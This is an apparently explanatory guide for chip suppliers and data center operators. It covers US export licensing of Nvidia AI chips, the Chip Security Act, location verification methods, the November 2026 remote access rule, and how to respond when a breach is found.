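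The first sizable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200 chips, roughly a tenth of what each company's US license was thought to allow, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve every purchase. Nvidia still forecast no data center revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

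In November, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. "Several" big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If "several" means four, that is roughly 40,000 chips, but nobody has published an exact total.

The stockpile was in Hong Kong partly because the two governments' rules left few other places for it. Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of their chips off the mainland, while the US policy covered only end users in Macau and China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. But Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run the chips. At 1.66 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 600,000 H200s would need about 1 gigawatt.

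On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation data center chips, which include the H200, to China. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts sales of these products at $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure may include other Hopper chips. Even if all the sales were H200s at $27,000 each, they would represent only about 89,000 chips, which suggests that Nvidia hadn't recorded most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sold.

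Kress gave no reason for the halt, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that she didn't say whether it was permanent. Nvidia was under pressure in Washington over its dealings in China, and one market analyst thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. Beijing's restrictions would also be enough reason to stop adding to the stockpile.

BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell, but each delivery also depended on Beijing's approval and on Nvidia's willingness to continue. A supply agreement should therefore treat the US license as one of several approvals, and the delivery schedule should show who is responsible for each and when it expires.

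### Approvals for G42 and Humain

The United States has also approved large sales to Gulf buyers whose governments want the chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 Blackwell chips. At 54,000 TPP per chip, that is about 1.9 billion TPP for each company, more than twice the AI Diffusion Rule's limit for most countries.

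Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department didn't publish them in detail. In its annual report, BIS says only that its agreements with the two countries include "strong security conditions." A server maker that supplies Humain therefore can't learn its duties from public documents. The licensee must tell each party in writing which conditions apply to it, and the server maker should have that notice before it agrees to a delivery date.

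G42 can now receive chips for approved users in the UAE without a license, at least until its place on BIS's approved list expires in April 2027. Humain still depends on its licenses because that list applies only to the UAE.

### Fitting deliveries to the license

Suppose a seller agrees to deliver 8,000 B200s to a Malaysian operator in eight quarterly lots of 1,000. The seller applies for a license to export all 8,000, but on June 1, 2027, BIS issues a license for only 5,000, valid for one year.

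| Lot | Due | Does the license cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 30, 2027 | Yes |
| 2 | September 30, 2027 | Yes |
| 3 | December 31, 2027 | Yes |
| 4 | March 31, 2028 | Yes |
| 5 | June 30, 2028 | No, it expires on May 31 |
| 6 to 8 | September 30, 2028, to March 31, 2029 | No |

The license covers enough chips for the fifth lot but expires a month too soon. The seller could ship that lot in May if the contract allows early delivery and the operator has the space and power. It could also ask BIS to extend the license, but it has to ask before the license expires, and an extension wouldn't add any chips. The last three lots need a second license in any case, so the seller may as well include the fifth in that application.

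When the seller should apply depends on how long it expects the review to take:

| Assumed review time | Basis | Apply by, for the fifth lot |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Limit in the rules | April 1, 2028 |
| 135 days | CSIS median, other exporters | February 16, 2028 |
| 210 days | CSIS median, companies selling to China | December 3, 2027 |
| 365 days | Some of the slower cases | July 1, 2027 |

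These dates leave no time for shipping or for answering BIS's questions. For an operator with Chinese tenants, the seller should probably apply by September 2027, when it has delivered only one or two lots. Expedited review is unlikely to help if the application is late, since Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe it as a procedure for exports urgently needed for national security or public safety.

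The seller also has to decide whether to apply for one license or several. A single license means one review, and its four-year term is long enough for most agreements. But a problem with one party or site can hold up the whole order. If an operator has two data centers and only one has Chinese tenants, separate applications can keep that site from delaying the other. For a customer with one site and stable owners, a single application is usually better.

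Until a lot has a license, the seller should avoid building anything that only the customer can use. A standard B200 server can go to a buyer elsewhere, but one with custom cooling for a site in Johor is much harder to resell. Suppliers to South Korean plants in China face the same problem every December because the licenses for those plants are annual.

### If BIS plans to refuse

BIS sends a letter before it denies an application. The letter gives the reasons, as far as national security allows, and any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider. If the letter is dated May 1, 2028, the seller has until May 21 to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on June 15, and the seller can appeal until July 30.

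An appeal can't save a delivery due on June 30, so the seller needs a fallback before the letter arrives. Depending on BIS's reasons, the operator could give up a restricted tenant or accept fewer chips. If the objection is to Malaysia itself, a contract clause that lets the operator move the delivery to Japan may help. Otherwise the seller should offer the lot to another customer while it can still sell for close to full price.

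### What the AI Overwatch Act would add

The AI Overwatch Act, which will probably become law as part of the defense bill, began as a way for Congress to review individual licenses. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) compares the procedure to the review of major arms sales. The bill as introduced would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip licenses for China (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). Congress could block a license during that time by enacting a joint resolution.

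The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a license the president supported. Congress has never blocked an arms sale this way. In 2019, Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override him. Delay would affect most sellers more than the risk of a blocked license. A review of 210 days would become at least 240 if the notice to Congress went out only when BIS was ready to approve, and each separate license could need its own notice.

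The latest version also includes a ban that, according to Eastland, aims to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the ban began on December 20, 2026, it would last until at least June 20, 2028. BIS already presumes it will deny such sales, so the ban would mainly prevent the administration from reversing that policy, as it did with the H200.

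It isn't clear whether the 30-day notice remains in the final text or would apply to the H200. Until Congress releases that text, a seller planning H200 deliveries to China should add 30 days to its schedule.

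## Verifying location and use after delivery

A seller that ships chips under a valid license doesn't know where they will be a year later. In late 2026, Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data center, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia.

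Chips can come to need a license when their users change, even if the chips never move. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time. A supplier that delivers quarterly also needs to know what happened to the last batch, because that may determine whether it can lawfully send the next one.

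### Ways to check where chips are

| Method | What it shows | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Working chips are at the site that day | Travel, staff time and access for every visit | The operator can stage replicas or bring chips in for the visit |
| Serial-number inventory | Which chips the operator appears to have | Low, if the supplier recorded the numbers at shipment | Someone can copy or swap the labels |
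| Software report from the chip | A genuine chip is running unaltered firmware | Nvidia's tool is free | The operator can leave chips out, and older chips can't sign their reports |
| Signal delay | A chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Estimates range from under $1 million over several years to $12.5 million a year | Networks can be slow, and attackers may steal a chip's key |

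*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates inspections and delay checks as the more effective methods, and suggests running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when a result looks wrong. BIS has a small budget and no system for accrediting outside auditors, so suppliers and operators will have to do much of this work themselves.

### Inspections and serial numbers

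Before a visit, the operator sends the inspector its inventory and a map of its server racks. The inspector then picks a random sample of chips, compares their serial numbers with the records and checks that the machines work. The sample should come from the supplier's shipping list, because an operator that has diverted chips may have removed them from its inventory.

A small sample will reveal a large diversion but probably not a small one. Suppose a supplier has delivered 10,000 chips to one site:

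| Chips missing | Chance that a sample of 30 includes a missing chip | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 29 |
| 100 | 26% | About 300 |
| 10 | 3% | About 2,600 |

In the Super Micro indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald recount, prosecutors allege that the defendants staged non-working replicas for inspection, in place of servers they had already shipped to China. The replicas allegedly had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector should therefore get the names of the operator's representatives in advance, check their credentials and have some of the machines run a task.

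A live video tour costs less than a visit. An employee carries the camera while the inspector gives directions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Unscripted directions matter because AI can now generate a convincing fake video feed in real time.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose having BIS pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data center much, because operators already replace chips that fail, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. BIS would first need a registry of who owns each chip, as well as embassy staff who can recognize a fake.

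### Reports from the chip's own software

Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, is a program that an operator installs on its servers. It sends data on each chip's condition and use to an online service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes the program as open source and read-only, meaning it can't change a server's settings.

The tool can also check a chip's identity through "attestation." The chip measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key stored on the chip. Nvidia's service then compares the result with the expected values. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. The service runs this check daily or on demand.

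A pass covers only the chips that the operator has enrolled. If a supplier delivered 4,000 chips and the tool lists 3,700 as healthy, the supplier needs to ask about the other 300, which could be in storage, under repair or in another country.

According to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, operators can filter the inventory report by location group or tag and download it as a CSV file. A report could therefore leave out an entire building, and anyone can edit a CSV file. The supplier should ask the operator to run an unfiltered report during a video call and compare the total with its own delivery records.

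Attestation works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The tool can monitor the older H100 and H200, but those chips can't sign their reports this way.

### How signal delay limits a chip's location

A delay check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It takes four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
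2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip. Because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the round trip takes 10 ms, the signal had at most 5 ms in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server:

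maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per ms

The chip also needs time to sign the number. If signing always takes at least 2 ms, the server can subtract that from the round-trip time, which lowers the limit to 800 km. A cautious inspector might instead raise the limit, because microwave links and newer hollow-core fibers carry signals at close to 300 km per ms. At that speed, the limit for a 10 ms round trip is 1,500 km.

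### Why slow networks weaken the proof

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and sometimes waits in queues. Suppose a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, 50 km from a landmark server in Singapore. Over a direct fiber, a signal's round trip would take 0.5 ms. If it takes 4 ms, the measurement shows only that the chip is within 400 km of the server. That still rules out China, since even the southern island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

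If network congestion slows the reply to 25 ms, the limit rises to 2,500 km, which includes Hainan. The check then can't prove whether the chip is inside or outside China. The server should therefore repeat the challenge many times and use the fastest reply, since network delays can only make a chip seem farther away.

A smuggler can slow the replies and blame the network. Making a distant chip seem close is much harder. A computer in Johor could receive the challenge for a chip in Shanghai, but it couldn't sign the reply without the chip's key. It would have to forward the challenge to Shanghai and wait for the signed reply, which would add at least 38 ms.

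If the smuggler extracts the key, the computer in Johor can answer by itself. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognized up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests, but it hasn't been shown to work across a large data center. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

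### How several servers narrow the area

Each server places the chip within a circle around itself, so using several servers narrows the location to the area where their circles overlap. Suppose two servers are 1,500 km apart and each places the chip within 1,000 km. Each circle covers about 3.1 million square kilometers, but the overlap is only about 450,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Sweden. A third server in another direction would shrink the area further.

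The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) with a dozen or more servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The figures are compatible because the first is a median and the second is a best case. Both describe the method in general, not Nvidia's tool. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* says that tool is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address.

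Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on Nvidia's H100. This shows that the method can run on real AI chips, but it is weaker evidence about how the method would perform against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

A location error of 60 miles rarely matters for telling whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It matters more near borders. Johor Bahru in Malaysia, for example, is only about 15 miles from Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding satellite positioning in such places, but the operator would probably have to install antennas.

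The cost of location verification is less certain. Two later works cite the same 2024 paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, but report different totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the cost at less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. Avellar and Grunewald report costs of up to $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even at $12.5 million a year, the servers would cost only $12.50 per chip annually if the network covered a million chips.

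Delay checks also work only when a chip is switched on and connected. They would have missed chips in warehouses, where Nvidia says it found many of Megaspeed's.

### What Nvidia now requires

Nvidia announced optional monitoring software in December 2025. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software would do little against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

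In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring Fleet Intelligence for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, which gives the company leverage over them.

On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-U.S. "neoclouds," companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites and that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. For comparison, Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000.

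Nvidia hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers or what happens to a company that refuses. An operator negotiating a long agreement should get those answers in writing.

It is also unclear who sees the location data. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that by default the tool doesn't require customers to share locations with Nvidia or the US government, but Jacobs says Nvidia can see when its chips appear in forbidden regions. The data passes through a service that Nvidia runs, so the practical question is whether Nvidia's compliance staff are allowed to look at it. A supplier other than Nvidia will have to get the reports from the operator.

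### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking, and it will probably become law as part of the defense bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version unanimously in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the permitted mechanisms include inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips.

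*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) sets out the deadlines in the March text. The last column assumes that the president signs the bill on December 20, 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a security mechanism for exported chips | One year | December 20, 2027 |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering to BIS | One year | December 20, 2027 |
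| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 20, 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Two years after the assessment | December 20, 2030 |

The first version of the bill, from May 2025, allowed only 180 days for the first two steps. Commerce could still act sooner than the March text requires. A seller that signs a three-year agreement in January 2027 should expect the first requirement to cover at least the last two years of deliveries. It should also agree with the buyer now on who will pay for the checks.

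Readers of the bill disagree about who chooses the method. Rehman says Commerce does, but the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies can choose. Under the March text, Commerce must require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification," and it could do that by naming one method or by accepting several. Until Commerce writes the rule, a seller shouldn't assume that an annual inspection will be enough.

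Rehman mainly criticizes the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or unannounced. An operator that knows the date can move evidence out or bring borrowed servers in. Rehman has no legal training, but this criticism doesn't require it, and the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case support the point. But data centers need some notice to arrange access and protect their tenants. A supplier's audit clause could address both concerns by permitting a set number of visits a year, on dates the supplier chooses, with 48 hours' notice.

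### Whether chip tracking is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this."

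Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Nvidia's November 30 announcement is better evidence, because a company wouldn't normally require its customers to use a tool that can't work. The announcement makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for newer Nvidia chips in data centers with an internet connection.

The objection that the checks are untested is stronger, because monitoring 100,000 chips for cooperative customers is easier than catching a customer who cheats. The bill's supporters can answer that imperfect checks are still useful, since each one makes smuggling slower and more expensive. That justifies requiring checks, but not treating a passed check as proof of compliance.

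Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate advanced chips. The license would have to be verified before a chip could connect.

### Tracking tenants and their computing power

Location checks can't show who is using a chip. A data center operator needs a separate register that lists, for each tenant:

- its legal name, ultimate parent and the parent's headquarters, with the source and date of that information
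- the number and model of chips it can use at each site, and their aggregate TPP
- any other company for which it uses the computing power or to which it supplies models
- the dates on which its capacity started, changed and ended

The operator should update the register before it gives a tenant more chips and whenever a tenant reports a new owner. It can also check whether each tenant's use fits its business. A small biology laboratory that suddenly rents 500 chips may have a good reason, but the operator should ask what it is.

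Suppose an operator in Japan counts all its restricted tenants together against the 12 million threshold:

| Date | Change | Restricted tenants' aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| January | A Chinese-owned tenant rents 300 H200s | 4,749,600 |
| April | The same tenant adds 100 B200s | 8,349,600 |
| September | A Chinese group buys a Korean tenant that rents 250 H200s | 12,307,600 |

The September purchase puts the operator over the threshold even though no tenant has rented more chips. If the operator learns of the purchase before it closes, it can apply for a license or take back 20 H200s, which would bring the total to 11,990,960. If it learns afterward, it may already be in violation. Tenants' contracts therefore need the same ownership-change clause as the operator's own contract.

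Aggregate TPP counts chips, not hours of use, so an operator that relies on utilization charts or electricity bills could focus on the wrong tenant. A tenant with 800 H200s that are idle 90% of the time exceeds the threshold, while one that runs 300 almost constantly stays well below it despite doing more than three times as much computing. The operator should instead use its allocation records, which show how many chips each tenant could access at any moment.

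Cloud tenants can often add capacity automatically, so a fixed limit in the software that assigns chips is safer than a monthly review, which would reveal a breach only after it happened. The operator might set the limit for all restricted tenants at 10 million TPP to leave a margin for an unexpected takeover.

### What a supplier can reasonably ask to see

According to National Law Review, BIS expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of a data center's customer checks, so an operator can't reasonably refuse all questions about its tenants. Nvidia now asks neoclouds for assurances that they won't install its chips in restricted regions or let restricted companies use them remotely, according to Digi24's *Nvidia înăspreşte controalele asupra exporturilor de cipuri pentru IA*. Neoclouds usually buy from server makers, which should ask for the same assurances and for evidence to support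 them.

| Subject | What to request | When |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A full inventory with serial numbers and site addresses | Before each delivery |
| Identity | Attestation results, for chips that support it | Before each delivery |
| Restricted tenants | Their names, ultimate parents and highest aggregate TPP since the last report | Before each delivery and after any change |
| Other tenants | Evidence of where their ultimate parents are headquartered | At signing, then yearly and after any change |
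| The operator's own checks | An independent review of a sample of tenant files and allocation records | Yearly |

The supplier can calculate aggregate TPP without seeing a tenant's models, training data or prices. If an operator won't disclose tenants' names because it also competes with the supplier, an independent auditor could examine the files and report the totals. The supplier should agree in advance that it can see the underlying records if the auditor finds a problem, since it may have to explain its decision to BIS.

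### Privacy and security

Operators have good reasons to be cautious about monitoring software, because data on power and chip use could reveal when a tenant is training a large model or how much spare capacity an operator has. Nvidia lets customers inspect the software's code and save a sample of its output, so an operator can check what leaves its servers. The operator should still get written limits on who at Nvidia may use the data and for what.

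A delay check reveals a chip's identity and approximate location to the landmark server, but nothing about the work the chip is doing. An operator that objects to full monitoring might therefore accept a delay check alone.

Some customers fear that a tracking feature could also let someone disable their chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors," or hidden ways into a system, which Nvidia denies having. According to Jacobs, Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a chip or change how it behaves.

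The Chip Security Act addresses the same fear, though less firmly than some supporters suggest. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill prohibits kill switches, but the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. A manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, so a worried buyer should ask the seller to promise in the contract not to.

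Data centers disconnected from the internet for security can't respond to a landmark server or send reports to Nvidia. The March text would let them use on-site audits instead. A supplier to such a site should agree on the inspectors' security clearances before the first delivery, because arranging them later could delay the next delivery.

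## Acting when a rule changes or a breach is found

BIS announced the remote access rule on Sunday, November 15, 2026, and it took effect that Thursday. In those four days, suppliers had to read the rule, find the orders it affected and stop any shipment that was about to need a license. A company can do this in time if it already knows who watches for new rules and who can stop a shipment, and if it can search its order data, but four days is too short to set all of that up.

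### Where changes appear

| Source | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Federal Register public inspection page | BIS rules and Entity List additions, before official publication |
| BIS press releases and email notifications | Early copies of rules, and guidance that has no formal publication date |
| Treasury's sanctions updates | Newly listed people and companies |
| Gazettes and trade ministry notices in every country on the route | New permits, lists and suspensions |
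| Messages from suppliers | License conditions, is-informed letters and private sales limits |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement linked to the text of the remote access rule a day before the rule appeared on the public inspection page. The May 2026 guidance on subsidiaries of Chinese companies is dated a Sunday. Someone therefore has to check for new rules and guidance on weekends, with a deputy to cover holidays.

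A company should compare its compliance calendar with the current rules every week, because existing deadlines can change too. For example, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the deadline for chip designers' applications only six days before it would have passed.

### Who decides what a change means

One named person should have the power to stop any shipment, even before the legal analysis is finished, since a day's delay usually costs much less than a violation. Nobody in sales should be able to release a stopped shipment.

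Law firms publish useful summaries within days, but a company should check them against the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes restricted customers as including companies that people in China own or control, but the license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A supplier must ask about the wider group of owners, but a Singapore company isn't restricted just because its founder lives in Beijing.

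The rule requires data centers to obtain a license for existing services within 90 days. A&O Shearman calls this a "90-day license application window," but an operator that applied on the last day would almost certainly miss the deadline.

The person who decides should write a short memo that records the rule text used, the orders affected, any unclear points and the reasons for each choice. If BIS later publishes an answer to one of the unclear points, the company can quickly find the decisions that depended on it.

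### The data to have ready

For every open order, the company should be able to search:

- the full ECCN, the chip model, its TPP and the quantity
- every party, its ultimate parent and the parent's headquarters
- the address where the chips will run
- the restricted tenants at that site and at any linked sites, with their aggregate TPP
- the license or exception, its expiry date and the quantity left
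- where the goods are now and when they should arrive

With these fields, finding the orders affected by the remote access rule takes minutes. The search starts with every undelivered 3A090.a, 3A090.b, 4A090 and ".z" item. It then selects orders for the five newly covered countries, except those for US-headquartered companies, and orders for any foreign data center with more than 12 million TPP of restricted use or an incomplete tenant list.

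A supplier that had never asked operators about their tenants would have had to hold nearly every order for a foreign data center. Suppliers also need tenant information for chips they have already delivered, because Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a continuing duty to monitor how those chips are used.

### The remote access rule, date by date

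The version of the rule that companies first saw had no effective date. In its place, BIS had left an instruction to insert the publication date, with a note that publication was scheduled for November 19. Companies had to treat every deadline as provisional until then.

| Date | What happens | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, November 15, 2026 | BIS announces the rule | |
| Monday, November 16 | BIS files it for public inspection | |
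| Thursday, November 19 | The rule takes effect | Date of publication |
| Tuesday, December 1 | First monthly reports due | First business day of the next month |
| Saturday, December 19 | Shipments already under way must finish | 30 days after publication |
| Monday, January 4, 2027 | Reports on December shipments due | First business day of the next month |
| Tuesday, January 19 | Public comments due | 60 days after publication, moved past a holiday |
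| Wednesday, February 17 | Existing data center services need a license | 90 days after the effective date |

Legal 500 gives January 18 as the comment deadline, while Morrison Foerster gives January 19. January 18 is sixty days from publication, but it is a federal holiday. A company shouldn't assume that the December 19 deadline, which falls on a weekend, also moves.

The first monthly report was easy to miss because a supplier that used the exemption for US companies on November 30 had to report the shipment the next day. The exemption depends on the report, so a supplier that forgot to file it may have made an unlicensed shipment and should get legal advice on correcting the mistake.

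To use the 30 days for shipments under way, a company needs evidence that the goods had left in time. Which goods qualify depends on the clause's wording. *Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items Expanded*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, quotes an earlier clause for Macau that covered goods "on dock for loading, on lighter, laden aboard" a carrier. Similar wording would cover servers waiting on the dock but not those still in the factory. The company should keep the port's receipt and the carrier's records, because an invoice doesn't show where the goods were.

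### Sorting an order book

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan has nine open orders on the morning of November 19. It has screened every party and has any Taiwanese permits it needs.

| Order | Facts | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malaysian operator, no restricted tenants. The servers left on November 17 and should arrive on December 4. | Ship | Keep proof of departure and arrival |
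| 2 | Same operator. The next lot is still in the warehouse. | Apply | Tell the buyer that the delivery date depends on the license |
| 3 | Brazilian operator, no restricted tenants. The servers are at sea and due on December 23. | Hold | Find faster transport, or unload where no license is needed and apply |
| 4 | US cloud company's site in Malaysia, no restricted tenants. The servers leave on November 27. | Ship | Send the required notice and report by December 1 |
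| 5 | German operator. A Chinese-owned tenant rents 400 of its 5,000 H200s. | Ship | Send the notice and record the tenant's 6.3 million TPP |
| 6 | Japanese operator that won't identify its tenants. | Hold | Get the information or apply for a license |
| 7 | Japanese operator. A Chinese-owned tenant rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H200s. | Apply | Ask whether the operator is also applying for its existing service |
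| 8 | Emirati operator that isn't on BIS's approved list, no restricted tenants. | Apply | Attach the ownership and tenant records |
| 9 | Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, ordering B200s. | Cancel | Review all earlier deliveries to this customer |

Three of the orders need a license, but they are not equally likely to get one. According to A&O Shearman, BIS presumes it will approve applications for the UAE, which improves the chances of order 8. BIS decides case by case on Malaysia and on data centers with restricted tenants, so the seller has less reason to promise a date for orders 2 and 7.

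Order 9 already needed a license before November 2026, and BIS reviews applications for chips this powerful with a presumption of denial. If the seller finds such an order only because it was checking against a new rule, its earlier checks failed, and it should find out whether it has already delivered to the same customer.

The seller also has to sort the orders again whenever the facts change. For example, BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies on November 23. If an order for one of them was marked "hold" or "apply" that morning, the seller would probably have moved it to "cancel."

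### Existing services and the February deadline

The 90-day period covers services that a data center was already providing, but not new hardware. The operator in order 7 may have until February 17 to get a license for its existing tenant, but its supplier has needed a license for new servers since November 19.

If BIS took its 2025 average of 62 days to process the application, an operator would have to apply by December 17 to have its license in time. At CSIS's median of 135 days for companies that didn't name China as a main market, it would have had to apply by October 5, six weeks before the rule existed.

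Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't explained what happens to a data center that applies but has no license when the 90 days end. The rule threatens "future export restrictions" but doesn't define them. An operator should therefore apply now and prepare to reduce the service on February 17.

For order 7, the operator would have to take back at least 243 of the tenant's 1,000 H200s. The remaining 757 would total about 11.98 million TPP, just under the threshold. Taking back more would leave a safer margin. The operator should notify the tenant well before February, because the tenant needs time to move its work.

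### Reviewing past deals

In the rule's introduction, BIS claims that its older control already covered some data centers serving Chinese companies. As quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS applies the control when a restricted company was the main remote user or bought the chips "directly or indirectly." A reviewer therefore has to find out who used the chips and who paid for them.

Before anyone reviews the files, the company should suspend automatic deletion of emails, chat messages, tenant lists and records of which chips each tenant could use. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, so a shipment from late November 2023 could lead to a penalty until late November 2028. Lawyers should direct the review so that the company can keep their advice confidential.

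The reviewers can begin with deliveries since November 17, 2023, to data centers that had Chinese customers. Three examples show how to set priorities:

- **A Chinese company paid the operator's deposit and rented 80% of the site.** This matches BIS's reading on both grounds, so the company should review it first.
- **A Chinese-owned tenant rented 40% of the site and had no part in the purchase.** This delivery seems to fall outside BIS's reading, though the reviewers should check whether other restricted tenants took the total above 50%.
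- **The site had no Chinese tenants at delivery, but one took 60% a year later.** The supplier may have had no reason to expect this. The operator has the more difficult question, because it changed the use.

The file on each delivery should include what employees knew at the time and any advice they relied on. According to Legal 500, BIS issued its earlier advice on computing services in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. A company that read that advice before shipping is in a much better position than one that finds it afterward.

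### Whether to disclose

A company usually starts a voluntary self-disclosure by sending BIS a short notice. It then has 180 days to send a full account, so a company that gave notice on December 15, 2026, would have until June 13, 2027. The company gets credit only if the notice arrives before the government has learned of the violation from someone else and begun investigating.

Under penalty guidelines that BIS revised in September 2024, disclosure generally halves the upper limit of the starting penalty. For an unlawful shipment worth $40 million, the limits would be:

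| Type of case | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $20 million | $40 million |
| Egregious | $40 million | $80 million |

BIS then adjusts the amount for other factors, including cooperation, management's involvement and the quality of the compliance program. A deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation also counts against the company.

A company that discloses a breach to BIS gives the agency evidence against itself, may expose its customers, and has to pay for an investigation that could spread to other deals. Disclosing to BIS also doesn't guarantee credit from the Justice Department. If employees may have broken the law on purpose, the company should consider disclosing to both at once.

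The choice is hardest when a deal was unlawful only if BIS is right about the older control. The company can describe the facts to BIS while disputing that they amount to a violation. This preserves its legal arguments but alerts BIS to the deal. Early disclosure is probably better in the first example above, where the Chinese company paid for the chips and used most of them. If a delivery's legality depends entirely on the 50% test, waiting for BIS to clarify its position is easier to defend, provided the company preserves its records and writes down its reasons.

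### Goods already involved in a violation

The EAR's General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, move, store, use, finance or service an item if they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. This applies even to a company that had no part in the violation.

Suppose a supplier learns that 200 of the 1,000 servers it delivered to a Thai operator are now in China. It can't repair those 200, send parts for them or update their software. If it can identify them by serial number, it may be able to keep supporting the other 800 after checking where they are. If it can't tell which servers were moved, it should stop supporting all 1,000.

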